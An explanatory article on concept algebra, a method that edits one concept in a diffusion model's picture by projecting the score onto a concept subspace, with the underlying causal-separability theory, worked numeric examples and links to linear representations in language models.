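# Concept algebra: editing concepts as subspaces of a text-to-image diffusion model's score

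## What is concept algebra, and what is the score that it edits?

Concept algebra is a way of changing one idea in a computer-generated picture, such as a person's sex or the style of a painting, while leaving the other ideas alone. It applies to text-to-image diffusion models, programs that turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. The name also covers the method's underlying theory of how such models represent ideas internally.

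Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) introduced concept algebra in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*. Their opening example is the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician". Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, produces pictures of men almost every time, although the prompt doesn't specify sex. With concept algebra, a user can replace the model's treatment of sex with the one it uses for "a person", or change the style to Fauvism, an early twentieth-century school of painting known for strong colours. The result should still be a portrait of a mathematician. Each edited picture starts from the same random noise as an unedited one, so a reader can compare the two directly.

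Wang and colleagues propose that a concept such as sex or style corresponds to a subspace of the score, a vector that the model computes at each step of making a picture. Concept algebra changes a concept by replacing only the part of the score that lies in that concept's subspace. They prove the correspondence under an assumption called causal separability, roughly that two concepts affect separately generated parts of the picture.

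*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* first appeared online on 7 February 2023 and reached its sixth version a year later. A workshop version, *Concept Algebra for Score-Based Conditional Model*, appeared at ICML 2023, a machine learning conference. Wang and colleagues, all at the University of Chicago, presented the finished paper in December 2023 at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

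Wang and colleagues present the mathematical framework, rather than the editing procedure, as their contribution. They mainly wanted to understand how these models represent concepts, and they call the ability to manipulate pictures a secondary motivation. It was not clear in advance that anything in the design of a diffusion model would lead its representations to support this kind of arithmetic. A concept that should have a subspace but lacks one would count against the theory, while a rival tool that edits pictures better would not.

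### From noise to picture

To train a diffusion model, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a real, captioned picture and have a neural network predict the noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise.

Generation reverses this process, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*. The program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to predict the noise in the picture, and the program subtracts some of that prediction and usually adds a little fresh noise. The slightly cleaner picture then goes back into the network. The picture is sharp after anywhere from a few dozen to a thousand steps.

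Anyone running this loop can alter the predicted noise before it is subtracted, without retraining the model. Every technique in this section intervenes at that point.

Stable Diffusion runs the loop on a compressed version of the picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the information in a digital picture is detail that people cannot see, and that diffusion models use a lot of computation on it. They trained an encoder that shrinks the picture and a decoder that restores it, and ran the diffusion model on the shrunken version. According to the developers' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* (CompVis), the encoder divides height and width by eight and keeps four numbers at each position. A full-colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers.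 For Stable Diffusion, the "picture" in the formulas below is this compressed one, and the score is a vector with 16,384 entries.

### The score

Write y for the noisy picture and x for the prompt. The score is

s(y, x) = ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability density of the picture y given the prompt x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to y. For each number in y, the score gives the rate at which the log density rises as that number increases. Moving the picture a small step in the direction of the score makes it fit the prompt better.

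A probability density needs a normalising constant to make it total one, but nobody can compute that constant over all possible pictures. Taking the logarithm turns the constant into a separate term that does not depend on y, so it drops out of the gradient. The logarithm also turns products of probabilities into sums, which is why adding and subtracting scores can be meaningful.

The network predicts noise, but this is nearly the same thing. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the relation as

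ε(y, x) ≈ −σ s(y, x)

where ε(y, x) is the predicted noise and σ measures how much noise the picture contains at that step. A picture with a single pixel shows why. Suppose its clean value is always 0 and σ is 0.5. The noisy pixel then follows a bell curve around 0, and the score of that curve at y is −y/σ². At y = 0.3 the score is −0.3/0.25 = −1.2, which points back down towards 0. The noise in the pixel, in units of σ, is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and −0.5 × −1.2 gives the same 0.6. Predicted noise points away from the clean picture and the score points towards it.

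At each step, the factor −σ is the same for every prompt, so adding, subtracting or projecting scores is equivalent to doing the same with noise predictions. The literature uses the two interchangeably.

The relation is approximate, partly because an ordinary neural network need not output the gradient of any function, as Ho and Salimans point out. Liu and colleagues judge this harmless because ordinary networks had performed about as well in earlier tests as networks built to output true gradients. Still, a theorem about exact scores applies to Stable Diffusion only to the extent that its noise predictions are accurate.

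### Classifier-free guidance

Practical systems exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans do it with a single network that makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (written ∅). To teach the network both, they blank out the caption at random during training. At each generation step the program then uses the combination

ε̂ = ε(y, ∅) + w [ε(y, x) − ε(y, ∅)]

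The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. The sample code from CompVis sets w to 7.5, so if the network predicts 0.20 for some entry without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the program goes on with 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. (Ho and Salimans write the formula slightly differently, and their w is one less than this one.)

By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) − log p(y) equals log p(x | y) plus a constant, so the bracket pushes guidance towards pictures from which the prompt would be easy to guess. Guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all used it (*Generative Models*, 2026).

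Guidance is already arithmetic on scores. It adds a multiple of one difference, and that difference contains everything that the prompt changes.

### Subspaces and projection

The idea of isolating a single concept comes from work on word embeddings, which assign each word a vector learned from text. The vector king − queen is close to man − woman, which suggests that sex corresponds to a direction in the vector space. Wang and colleagues treat this as the best-known precedent for their work.

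For example, an embedding with two numbers per word might represent woman as (3, 1), man as (4, 3), queen as (7, −1) and king as (8, 1). Then king − queen and man − woman both equal (1, 2), which is the sex direction here. The multiples of (1, 2) form a line through the origin. This line is a subspace, the set of all vectors that one can get by scaling and adding some given vectors. Two given vectors usually produce a plane, and more produce larger subspaces.

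Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the vector in the subspace that lies closest to it. For a line along u, the projection of v is

(v·u / u·u) u

where the dot product v·u multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For king this gives (8 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 2, so the projection is 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). The remainder, (6, −3), is perpendicular to the line.

| Word | Vector | Projection onto the sex line | Remainder |
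| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| woman | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| man | (4, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, −1) |
| queen | (7, −1) | (1, 2) | (6, −3) |
| king | (8, 1) | (2, 4) | (6, −3) |

King and queen have the same remainder, which holds their royal rank, and man and woman share a different one. Adding king's remainder to woman's projection gives (6, −3) + (1, 2) = (7, −1), which is queen. Adding the whole woman vector to king instead gives (11, 2), whose remainder is (8, −4), so this changes rank as well as sex.

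Concept algebra performs this kind of swap on scores, which is harder than doing it on word vectors. Unlike a word's vector, which is fixed, a prompt's score changes with the noisy picture, so the directions that correspond to sex can change too.

### Adding and subtracting whole scores

Before concept algebra, people already combined scores from several prompts, without any projection. Concept composition, the method of Liu and colleagues, extends the guidance formula to two or more prompts:

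ε̂ = ε(y, ∅) + w₁ [ε(y, x₁) − ε(y, ∅)] + w₂ [ε(y, x₂) − ε(y, ∅)]

With one prompt this is ordinary guidance. The derivation assumes that the concepts are independent once the picture is known, so that the probability of the picture given both prompts is proportional to

p(y) × [p(y | x₁) / p(y)] × [p(y | x₂) / p(y)]

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the product into the sum above, with both weights equal to 1. Changing the weights lets a user emphasize one prompt over the other.

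Liu and colleagues wanted pictures that contain everything in all the prompts, and addition works well for this. On CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with simple coloured solids, their method placed three objects at specified positions with an accuracy 24.02% higher than the best alternative they tried.

When the goal is to change only one concept, adding scores can change others too, because a prompt implies more than it states. Wang and colleagues give the example of "a nurse", which makes a hospital background likely without mentioning one. Adding the score of "a nurse" to change a person's profession therefore also pushes the image towards a hospital setting. The formula does not separate the wanted part of the added score from the rest.

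Negative prompting has the same weakness with the sign reversed. It is the common practice of naming something that the picture should not contain. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) describes the standard rule, which puts the unwanted prompt n in place of the empty one in the guidance formula:

ε̂ = ε(y, n) + w [ε(y, x) − ε(y, n)]

A variant by Liu and colleagues keeps ε(y, ∅) as the first term and changes only the bracket. A user who wants fewer men among the mathematicians might set n to "a man". But the score for "a man" also favours faces, bodies and whatever else usually appears in pictures of men, and the formula pushes away from all of it. In the invented embedding, king − man is (4, −2), so the subtraction removes the sex component and also a third of the remainder.

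Experiments on Stable Diffusion show that subtraction can disrupt the rest of a picture. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the picture each word acts on, over 30 generation steps, using ten pairs of prompts with ten random starting points each. Negative prompts took effect late, with nouns such as "glasses" peaking around the fifth step and adjectives levelling off around the tenth. They suggest this is because the network makes the positive and negative predictions separately and the two are combined only in the subtraction, so a negative prompt has nothing to act on until the positive prompt has produced the object.

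A negative prompt applied too early could distort the picture's layout or even add the object it was meant to remove. In one example, using "glasses" as a negative prompt during the first three steps put glasses on a person who would otherwise have had none.

Much of the damage that Ban and colleagues found came from when the negative prompt was applied, so these results do not directly test whether the score of an unwanted prompt also carries other concepts. Because of this timing problem, Ban and colleagues apply the negative prompt only in the middle steps, after the layout has formed, which removes objects with little change to the background. Wang and colleagues instead restrict the direction of the change, which can work only if a concept has its own directions in the score.

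## Why would a concept be a subspace of the score?

A concept has its own directions in the score if it controls its own part of the picture regardless of the other concepts. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* states this precisely as a proposition about probabilities. The proof is only a few lines long, but it depends on several definitions that build on one another.

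### Concepts and prompts

People who caption pictures mention some facts, such as who appears and in what style, and ignore others, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Wang and colleagues gather everything that matters for captioning into one hidden variable, C, and define a concept as any function of C. Sex, style, and the pair of sex and style are all concepts.

Most prompts leave part of C open. "A woman" fixes sex but not hair colour, and "a person" leaves both open. Each prompt x therefore corresponds to a probability distribution Qₓ over the values of C, called its concept distribution. The values of an open concept need not be equally likely, as in the earlier example of the mathematician prompt.

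The model behaves as if it first drew a value c from this distribution and then drew a picture to match:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) Qₓ(c)

The sum runs over all values of c. The prompt affects the picture only through its concept distribution, so two prompts with the same concept distribution must have the same score. We can therefore describe prompts in the theory by their concept distributions, regardless of wording.

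A representation, written Rep, is any rule that assigns a vector to each concept distribution. Take two concepts Z and W and a prompt that lets them vary independently, so that its concept distribution is a product Q_Z Q_W. The representation is arithmetically composable if

Rep(Q_Z Q_W) = Rep_Z(Q_Z) + Rep_W(Q_W)

where the first vector always lies in one subspace and the second always lies in another. Changing the distribution of Z then changes only the first vector. The invented word vectors for king, queen, man and woman have this property, with sex in one term and royal rank in the other.

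For text-to-image models, Wang and colleagues propose the score as the representation:

s[Q](y) = ∇ log Σ p(y | c) Q(c)

This gives a vector at every noisy picture y. They also define a centred score, which subtracts the score of a fixed reference distribution Q₀:

s̄[Q](y) = s[Q](y) − s[Q₀](y)

If the reference is the empty prompt, the centred score is the bracket in the guidance formula, apart from the factor −σ.

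### Causal separability and the proof

Concepts Z and W are causally separable if we can write the picture y as a smooth, invertible function of three parts, y_Z, y_W and a remainder ξ. The distribution of y_Z must depend only on Z, the distribution of y_W only on W, and ξ on neither. The three parts must also be independent given Z and W. If Z is a painting style, y_Z might be the palette and brushwork across the whole canvas, so a part need not be a region of the picture.

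Proposition 3.1 states that if Z and W are causally separable, the centred score is arithmetically composable with respect to them. The first step of the proof is that the density factorises:

p(y | z, w) = p(y_Z | z) × p(y_W | w) × p(ξ) × J(y)

J(y) corrects for how the reassembling function stretches space, and it doesn't depend on the prompt. When a prompt doesn't fix the values of Z and W but leaves them independent, the sum over their values becomes a sum over z times a sum over w. The density therefore still factorises, with p(y_Z | Q_Z) and p(y_W | Q_W) replacing the first two factors.

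The logarithm then turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

s[Q_Z Q_W](y) = ∇ log p(y_Z | Q_Z) + ∇ log p(y_W | Q_W) + ∇ log [p(ξ) J(y)]

The last term is the same for every prompt, so subtracting the reference's score cancels it. The other two terms are the vectors that the definition requires.

These vectors lie in subspaces because log p(y_Z | Q_Z) depends on the picture only through y_Z. Its gradient is therefore a linear combination of the gradients of the entries of y_Z, which depend on y but not on the prompt. The gradients of the entries span the concept subspace of Z at y. If y_Z has ten entries, the subspace has at most ten dimensions.

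The proposition doesn't limit the size of y_Z. A concept that affected nearly every aspect of a picture would have a subspace almost as large as the whole space, and restricting an edit to that subspace would achieve little. Experiments are needed to find out whether real concepts have small subspaces.

### A picture with two numbers

Suppose that a picture consists of two numbers. The first, y₁, follows a bell curve with mean z and variance 1, where z is 2 or −2. The second, y₂, independently follows a bell curve with mean w and variance 1, where w is 1 or −1. Here y_Z is y₁, y_W is y₂ and nothing is left over. A bell curve with mean m and variance 1 has the score m − y, so the score of the picture is (z − y₁, w − y₂). At y = (0.5, 0) this gives:

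| z | w | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | (1.5, 1) |
| −2 | 1 | (−2.5, 1) |
| 2 | −1 | (1.5, −1) |
| −2 | −1 | (−2.5, −1) |

Changing z from −2 to 2 adds (4, 0) to the score whatever the value of w, so the subspace of z is the first axis. Changing w moves the score only along the second axis.

The prompt must also let the two concepts vary independently. Suppose a prompt allows only two combinations, z = 2 with w = 1 and z = −2 with w = −1, each with probability one half. The second entry of the score is then 0.76 at y = (0.5, 0) and −0.76 at y = (−0.5, 0), although y₂ is 0 at both points. If z and w were independent, each with even odds, the entry would be 0 at both points. Because y₁ now provides evidence about w, the score no longer splits into a part for each concept. The prompt "a nurse" has this problem if sex is correlated with other features of the picture.

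The proposition guarantees vectors that add up, but they need not be perpendicular. Let u and v follow the two bell curves with means z and w, and let the picture be y₁ = u + v and y₂ = v. The concepts are still causally separable, with u and v as the parts. Raising z from −2 to 2 adds (4, −4) to the score, and raising w from −1 to 1 adds (0, 2). These directions are not perpendicular, so when editing z, a perpendicular projection onto its line would also pick up some of the contribution of w.

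### Mixing concept values is not averaging scores

In the original two-number example, suppose the prompt leaves z open with even odds, as "a person" might leave sex open. The density of y₁ now has two peaks, near 2 and −2. Its score is a weighted average of the scores for z = 2 and z = −2. Each weight is the probability of that z given the picture so far, so the weights depend on y. At y₁ = 0.5, the bell curve around 2 is about 7.4 times as high as the one around −2, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The score on the first axis is 0.88 × 1.5 + 0.12 × (−2.5), or about 1.02.

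Averaging the two scores with equal weights instead gives −0.5, the score of a single bell curve centred on 0, halfway between the two means. The average therefore moves y₁ down towards 0, the low point between the mixture's peaks, whereas the mixture's score moves it up towards 2, the nearer peak. Both moves are along the first axis, so both change only z.

A mixture over sex produces some men and some women, while averaging the scores for "a man" and "a woman" tends to produce androgynous people. A user who wants variety therefore needs the score of a prompt that leaves the concept unspecified.

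Language models show the same contrast. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn a vector into probabilities by the softmax rule, which exponentiates a value for each possible output and rescales the results to total one. Averaging two such vectors favours outputs that are likely under both. In a model that matches text to images, averaging the vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog" raised the probability of a picture of a black-and-white dog well above its level for either phrase. A true mixture requires averaging in a second set of coordinates, the expected values of the output vectors. The proofs cover only softmax models.

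### Where separability fails

Wang and colleagues illustrate the failure of causal separability with sex and species. Male deer have antlers but men don't, so the first step of the proof fails because one cannot generate the part of the picture that sex controls without knowing whether the animal is a deer or a human.

Suppose we change the two-number picture so that sex moves the mean of y₁ between 2 and −2 for humans and the mean of y₂ between 2 and −2 for deer, with the other mean staying at 0 in each case. Changing sex then shifts the score by (4, 0) for humans and (0, 4) for deer. An edit direction learned from deer would change only the second axis, where the human score has no information about sex.

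Wang and colleagues ran this test on Stable Diffusion. They took a sex direction from the prompts "buck" and "doe" and used it to edit pictures of a nurse, and the nurse's sex did not change. The result fits the theory, but this single demonstration doesn't rule out other causes, such as poor noise predictions for the deer prompts.

The evidence from food is less clear. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, estimated a subspace for regional cuisine and projected the outputs for many combinations of region and ingredient onto it. If region and ingredient were separable, the ingredient would not affect these projections. They measured how well the projections clustered by region with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, more distinct clusters. They then normalised the projections by the mean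 and variance for each ingredient and measured again. A large improvement in the score suggests that the ingredient had been shifting the projections.

With prompts of the form "chicken in Chinese cuisine", the silhouette score rose from 0.33 to 0.61. With "food in Chinese cuisine made with chicken", it rose only from 0.61 to 0.63. The concepts were the same, but the second wording initially separated them much better. The theory doesn't account for this effect, because it treats prompts with the same concept distribution as interchangeable. In practice, wording can affect both the concept distribution and the estimate of the subspace.

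Foods with strong regional ties did worse. When Zeng and colleagues tried to turn bread into Japanese cuisine, the silhouette score was −0.17 before normalising and 0.54 after, and the edited picture showed sushi with a bread-like top. However, a low score does not always mean a lack of separability. For cooking techniques applied to chicken, one score was 0.11 both before and after normalising, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the subspace may have captured too little.

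In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) later derived a similar condition for adding whole scores. They proved that a sum of scores describes pictures with the intended feature from each prompt if some invertible transformation of the picture gives each prompt its own set of coordinates to change, with the other coordinates following a common background. The transformation doesn't have to be known. In their examples, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat" but gave odd results with "photo of a horse", because the two prompts specify conflicting subjects.

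The condition does not guarantee that a diffusion model can generate the pictures, because generation passes through noisy versions of them, where the coordinates may no longer be independent. Bradley and colleagues could guarantee generation only for orthogonal transformations, such as rotations. When they combined coloured objects, yellow worked with blue, cyan and magenta but failed with red, green, brown and grey, although their theorem for noise-free pictures covers all these pairs.

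### From scores to language models

The score is the network's output, up to the factor −σ, so Proposition 3.1 doesn't cover the hidden layers or depend on their design. Wang and colleagues conclude that subspace structure comes from probability theory rather than a particular architecture. They told the paper's reviewers that it "appears to be a generic feature of probability distributions".

The proof does not fully support the word "generic". The logarithm turns products into sums for any distribution, but the distribution factors into a product only when the concepts are causally separable, which depends on the pictures. Species and sex are not separable in pictures of deer, for example, because antlers depend on both, so the argument would fail for them with any architecture.

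In their reply, Wang and colleagues also considered whether their argument could explain the linear representation hypothesis. Many researchers hold this hypothesis, which says that transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent concepts as directions in their internal vectors. Wang and colleagues said that someone would first have to work out how a transformer's internal vectors relate to the log probabilities of its outputs. They offered one guess, which they called very speculative. Training often treats the internal vector as the natural parameter of an exponential family, a class of distributions whose log probabilities are linear in that parameter apart from a normalising term. Additive structure might then arise for the same reason as it does in scores.

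At the last layer of a language model, the relation is known exactly. The model computes a vector λ(x) for the text so far and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word, and softmax gives

log P(y | x) = λ(x)·γ(y) − log N(x)

where N(x) is the normalising constant. Words are discrete, so there is no gradient with respect to y. One can compare two words instead, and N(x) then cancels, much as the normalising constant drops out of the score:

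log P(queen | x) − log P(king | x) = λ(x)·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) built on this relation in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Following concept algebra, which Veitch helped invent, they treat a concept as a hidden variable that the text influences and that in turn influences the output. They call a concept linearly represented if all word pairs that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, have differences pointing in the same direction. They prove that this direction can be used to measure the concept, and that moving λ(x) in a matching direction can change the concept without changing others that are causally separable from it.

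Park, Choe and Veitch keep the term "causally separable" but change its meaning. They call two concepts separable if every combination of their values exists, so that each can vary freely without the other. Sex and the choice between English and French qualify, because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not. This condition is weaker than the condition for pictures, which requires separately generated parts. Sex and species would meet the weaker condition, because man, woman, buck and doe cover all four combinations, but they fail the one for pictures. The weaker condition does not imply that the difference between buck and doe is parallel to the difference between man and woman. Park, Choe and Veitch assume such a shared direction in their theorems and look for it in experiments.

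They also found that training doesn't determine the angles between directions, because one can stretch all the γ vectors and make a compensating change to the λ vectors without changing any probability. Ordinary perpendicularity therefore has no special status, so they use a different measure of angle, the causal inner product, which makes separable concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats separability as a matter of degree. Values of the inner product near zero indicate that two concepts are approximately separable, and larger values indicate an association between them.

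The score has no such freedom, since its entries correspond to the numbers in the compressed picture. But the example with u and v shows that separable concepts are not always perpendicular there.

Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence for separability. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite later findings that random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces, and that the adjustment behind the causal inner product can make vectors nearly perpendicular without causal separability.

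*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) came closer to supplying the missing step. In its simplified model of language, hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word, and the text partly reveals them. The paper first supposes that the language model has learned the right odds for a concept, and that these odds are the same in every text that leaves the concept open. The odds are the same, for example, when the concepts are independent. All the word differences for that concept are then parallel, apart from components in directions that such texts do not determine.

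When the odds vary, training can still produce linearity. Jiang and colleagues isolated one part of the learning problem, in which the model must distinguish texts that fix a concept one way from texts that fix it the other way. They proved that if the text vectors stay fixed, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, gradually lines up all the word differences for that concept. They too conclude that linearity is not specific to an architecture, but their explanation depends on softmax and on the training procedure, neither of which appears in Proposition 3.1. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) assumes linear concept subspaces and examines when they can be recovered from data.

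Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs by Park, Choe and Veitch and by Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, where the vector directly sets the output probabilities. Proposition 3.1 similarly covers only the score. The evidence from inside language models is mixed. The survey describes experiments in which middle layers represent the days of the week as points on a circle. This counts against every concept being a single direction, but it is compatible with concepts being subspaces, because a circle lies in a plane.

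## How is a concept's subspace found and edited?

When two concepts are causally separable, changing one in the prompt moves the score only within that concept's subspace. A user can therefore find the subspace by varying the concept and recording how the score changes. Concept algebra repeats this at every step of generation.

The user supplies an original prompt, such as "a portrait of a mathematician", and a new prompt with the desired treatment of the concept, such as "a person". The user also supplies spanning prompts, which differ from one another only in the target concept. Wang and colleagues used "a man" and "a woman" for sex, and a list of 28 styles for style.

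### One generation step

Let y be the current noisy picture. The program then does the following:

1. It runs the network on y with each spanning prompt x₀, x₁, …, xₖ.
2. It takes x₀ as the baseline and computes the differences s(y, xᵢ) − s(y, x₀). Whatever the spanning prompts have in common cancels out.
3. It puts the differences side by side in a matrix and computes the singular vectors u₁, u₂, and so on. These are perpendicular vectors of length 1, ordered by how much of the differences lies along each. The program keeps the leading ones.
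4. It forms the projection P = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + …, with one term for each vector that it kept.
5. It runs the network on y with the original and new prompts and combines their scores:

s_edit = (I − P) s_orig + P s_new

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Rearranging the formula gives

s_edit = s_orig + P (s_new − s_orig)

The program projects the difference between the two prompts' scores onto the concept's subspace, using the projection P, and adds the result to the original prompt's score. The edited score would equal the new prompt's score if P were the identity, and the original prompt's score if P were zero. The theory uses centred scores, which have a reference score subtracted, but the program can use ordinary scores because the reference score cancels in the difference.

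Dropping the weaker singular vectors protects against errors in the network's predictions. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers and the concept affects only the first, but small errors make the differences (4, 0.1) and (−2, 0.1). The leading singular vector is about (1, 0.01), and the strengths of the two vectors (their singular values) are 4.47 and 0.13. Keeping only the leading vector gives almost the right line. If both were kept, P would be the identity, so the edit would replace the whole score.

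### A different subspace for every noisy picture

P depends on y, so in this theory the direction that changes a concept can vary with y. Suppose one concept controls how far the point (y₁, y₂) lies from the origin and another controls its angle. Increasing the distance means moving right from (1, 0) but up from (0, 1). A direction found at (1, 0) and reused at (0, 1) would change the angle instead. The program therefore recomputes P at each step, using the picture the edit has produced so far.

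Recomputing P slows generation. Ordinary guided generation runs the network twice per step. Editing the concept of sex takes five runs per step, one each for the two spanning prompts, the original prompt, the new prompt and the empty prompt. Editing style takes about thirty. Over 50 steps, an unedited picture takes 100 runs, an edit to sex takes 250, and an edit to style takes about 1,500.

The projection adds little computation because the program only needs the dot products of the score difference with the few vectors it kept. It doesn't have to write out the full matrix P, which for Stable Diffusion would have 16,384 × 16,384 entries, or about 268 million.

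Wang and colleagues also describe a variant in which a mask marks the entries of the score that belong to the concept. P keeps those entries of the difference and sets the others to zero, so the edit acts only on those parts of the compressed picture. This suits a concept that occupies one area, such as the object in the foreground, but not style, which affects the whole picture. In the two-number picture from the previous section, where each concept controls one number, the mask and the singular vectors give the same P.

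### How many dimensions a concept needs

A concept with L possible values needs a subspace of at most L − 1 dimensions (Wang et al., Propositions 4.1, 5.1 and 5.2). This is because the score for a prompt that leaves the concept open is a weighted average of the scores for the individual values, with weights that add up to one. Subtracting the baseline value's score therefore leaves a combination of the L − 1 differences between the other values' scores and the baseline's.

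If sex has two values, the difference between the scores for "a man" and "a woman" is enough to define its subspace. These two prompts also cover "a person", because its score lies on the line between theirs if the rest of the content is the same.

When a concept is built from smaller, causally separable ones, its subspace needs no more dimensions than theirs combined. For example, ten dimensions are enough for ten yes-or-no properties, because each property contributes its own vector to the score and needs only one dimension. The first bound would allow 1,023 dimensions, because it counts all 1,024 combinations of the properties.

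Nobody can list every style. Twenty-eight spanning prompts give 27 differences, so the subspace has at most 27 dimensions. It may still cover unlisted styles if style consists of a modest number of separable properties, such as palette and brushwork. The propositions don't establish that real styles divide this way.

The choice of spanning prompts also matters. Zeng and colleagues, who tested the method on food, recommend prompts whose shared content is easy to generate with every value of the concept. They used one prompt per cuisine and suspected that this exaggerated the model's tendencies. For example, if the model's pictures of Japanese cuisine mostly show sushi, sushi becomes part of the estimated subspace.

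### A worked edit

In the two-number picture, y₁ follows a bell curve centered on z, and y₂ follows one centered on w. The original prompt has z = 2 and w = 1, and its score at y = (0.5, 0) is (1.5, 1). The user wants to change z to −2 and leave w alone, but chooses a new prompt that also changes w to −1. The new prompt's score at the same point is (−2.5, −1).

When the spanning prompts differ only in z, their scores differ only along the first axis, so P keeps the first entry and removes the second. The difference between the new and original scores is (−4, −2). Projecting it gives (−4, 0), which removes the unwanted change in w. The edited score is (1.5, 1) + (−4, 0) = (−2.5, 1), which is exactly the score for z = −2 and w = 1.

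If the new prompt instead makes both values of z equally likely, the edited score is (1.02, 1), which moves y₁ towards the nearer peak. So with "a person" as the new prompt, the random starting noise helps determine whether the picture shows a man or a woman.

### When the subspaces are not perpendicular

The edit worked because z and w move the score in perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that w controls the sum of the two numbers, so that y₁ + y₂ follows a bell curve around w, independently of y₁. The concepts are still causally separable. Changing z still moves the score only along the first axis, but changing w now moves it along (1, 1).

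At y = (0.5, 0), the scores are:

| Prompt | z | w | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | 1 | (2, 0.5) |
| New | −2 | −1 | (−4, −1.5) |
| Wanted | −2 | 1 | (−2, 0.5) |

The difference between the new and original scores is (−6, −2), and its projection onto the first axis is (−6, 0). The edit therefore gives (−4, 0.5) instead of (−2, 0.5). The extra −2 appears because changing w from 1 to −1 adds (−2, −2) to the score, and the projection keeps the first entry. This example is arithmetic from the definitions in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, not a published finding.

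If the new prompt keeps w at 1, the difference is (−4, 0) and the edit gives the intended score. Wang and colleagues avoid the error in their style edits, where the new prompt changes only the style of the original and keeps its content. Their sex edit of the mathematician is more prone to the error, because "a person" also drops the profession. In Zeng and colleagues' account of the method, the new prompt shares its content with the spanning prompts rather than the original, so the same error can occur.

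Another remedy is to split the difference along both subspaces. Here (−6, −2) equals −4 × (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 1), and adding only the first term gives the right answer. But this requires knowing the directions of everything else in the picture, whereas concept algebra needs spanning prompts only for the target concept.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) gives some evidence about the angles in SDXL, a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion. Bradley used 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories, subtracted the hidden-layer activity for the empty prompt from the activity for each one, and compared the directions of the results. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. The categories were less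 distinct in the network's output, where concept algebra works.

If two directions in the score had a similarity of 0.3, projecting onto one would keep 30% of a change along the other. Bradley's figures may overstate the overlap because some prompts share wording such as "highly detailed photograph".

The angle matters only because the projection is perpendicular, so methods that add whole scores don't face this problem. *Learning to Be Different* (2026), a study of robot control, notes that a standard sufficient condition for adding scores implies that the differences are perpendicular, but that addition can succeed even when they are not.

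### Separability at every noise level

Proposition 3.1 is about a single probability density, but a diffusion model uses a different density at each noise level. The theory therefore requires causal separability at every level, and concepts that are separable in clean pictures can become inseparable when noise is added.

The last example shows how. Its separate parts are y₁ and y₁ + y₂. The program adds independent noise to y₁ and y₂, so the noise in y₁ enters both parts and makes them dependent. Suppose the prompt leaves z open with even odds and the noisy picture is (0.5, 0). The probability that z is 2, given the picture, is then as follows:

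| Variance of the added noise | If w = 1 | If w = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Without noise, w has no effect on this probability. At a noise variance of 1, w has a large effect. Because the probability sets the weights in the score, the score then no longer splits into one term for z and another for w. At a variance of 100, the noise hides nearly everything and the effect almost vanishes.

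The direction for z also changes, from (1, 0) without noise to (2, −1) at a noise variance of 1. Concept algebra can follow this change because it recomputes P at each step, but recomputing P can't restore the split.

Bradley and colleagues give a condition, called factorised conditionals, for adding whole scores without any projection. In one case it covers, each prompt controls its own independent group of pixel values. Noise does no harm in this case, because it enters each value independently and so the groups stay independent at every noise level. Ordinary generation from the summed scores then produces the right pictures.

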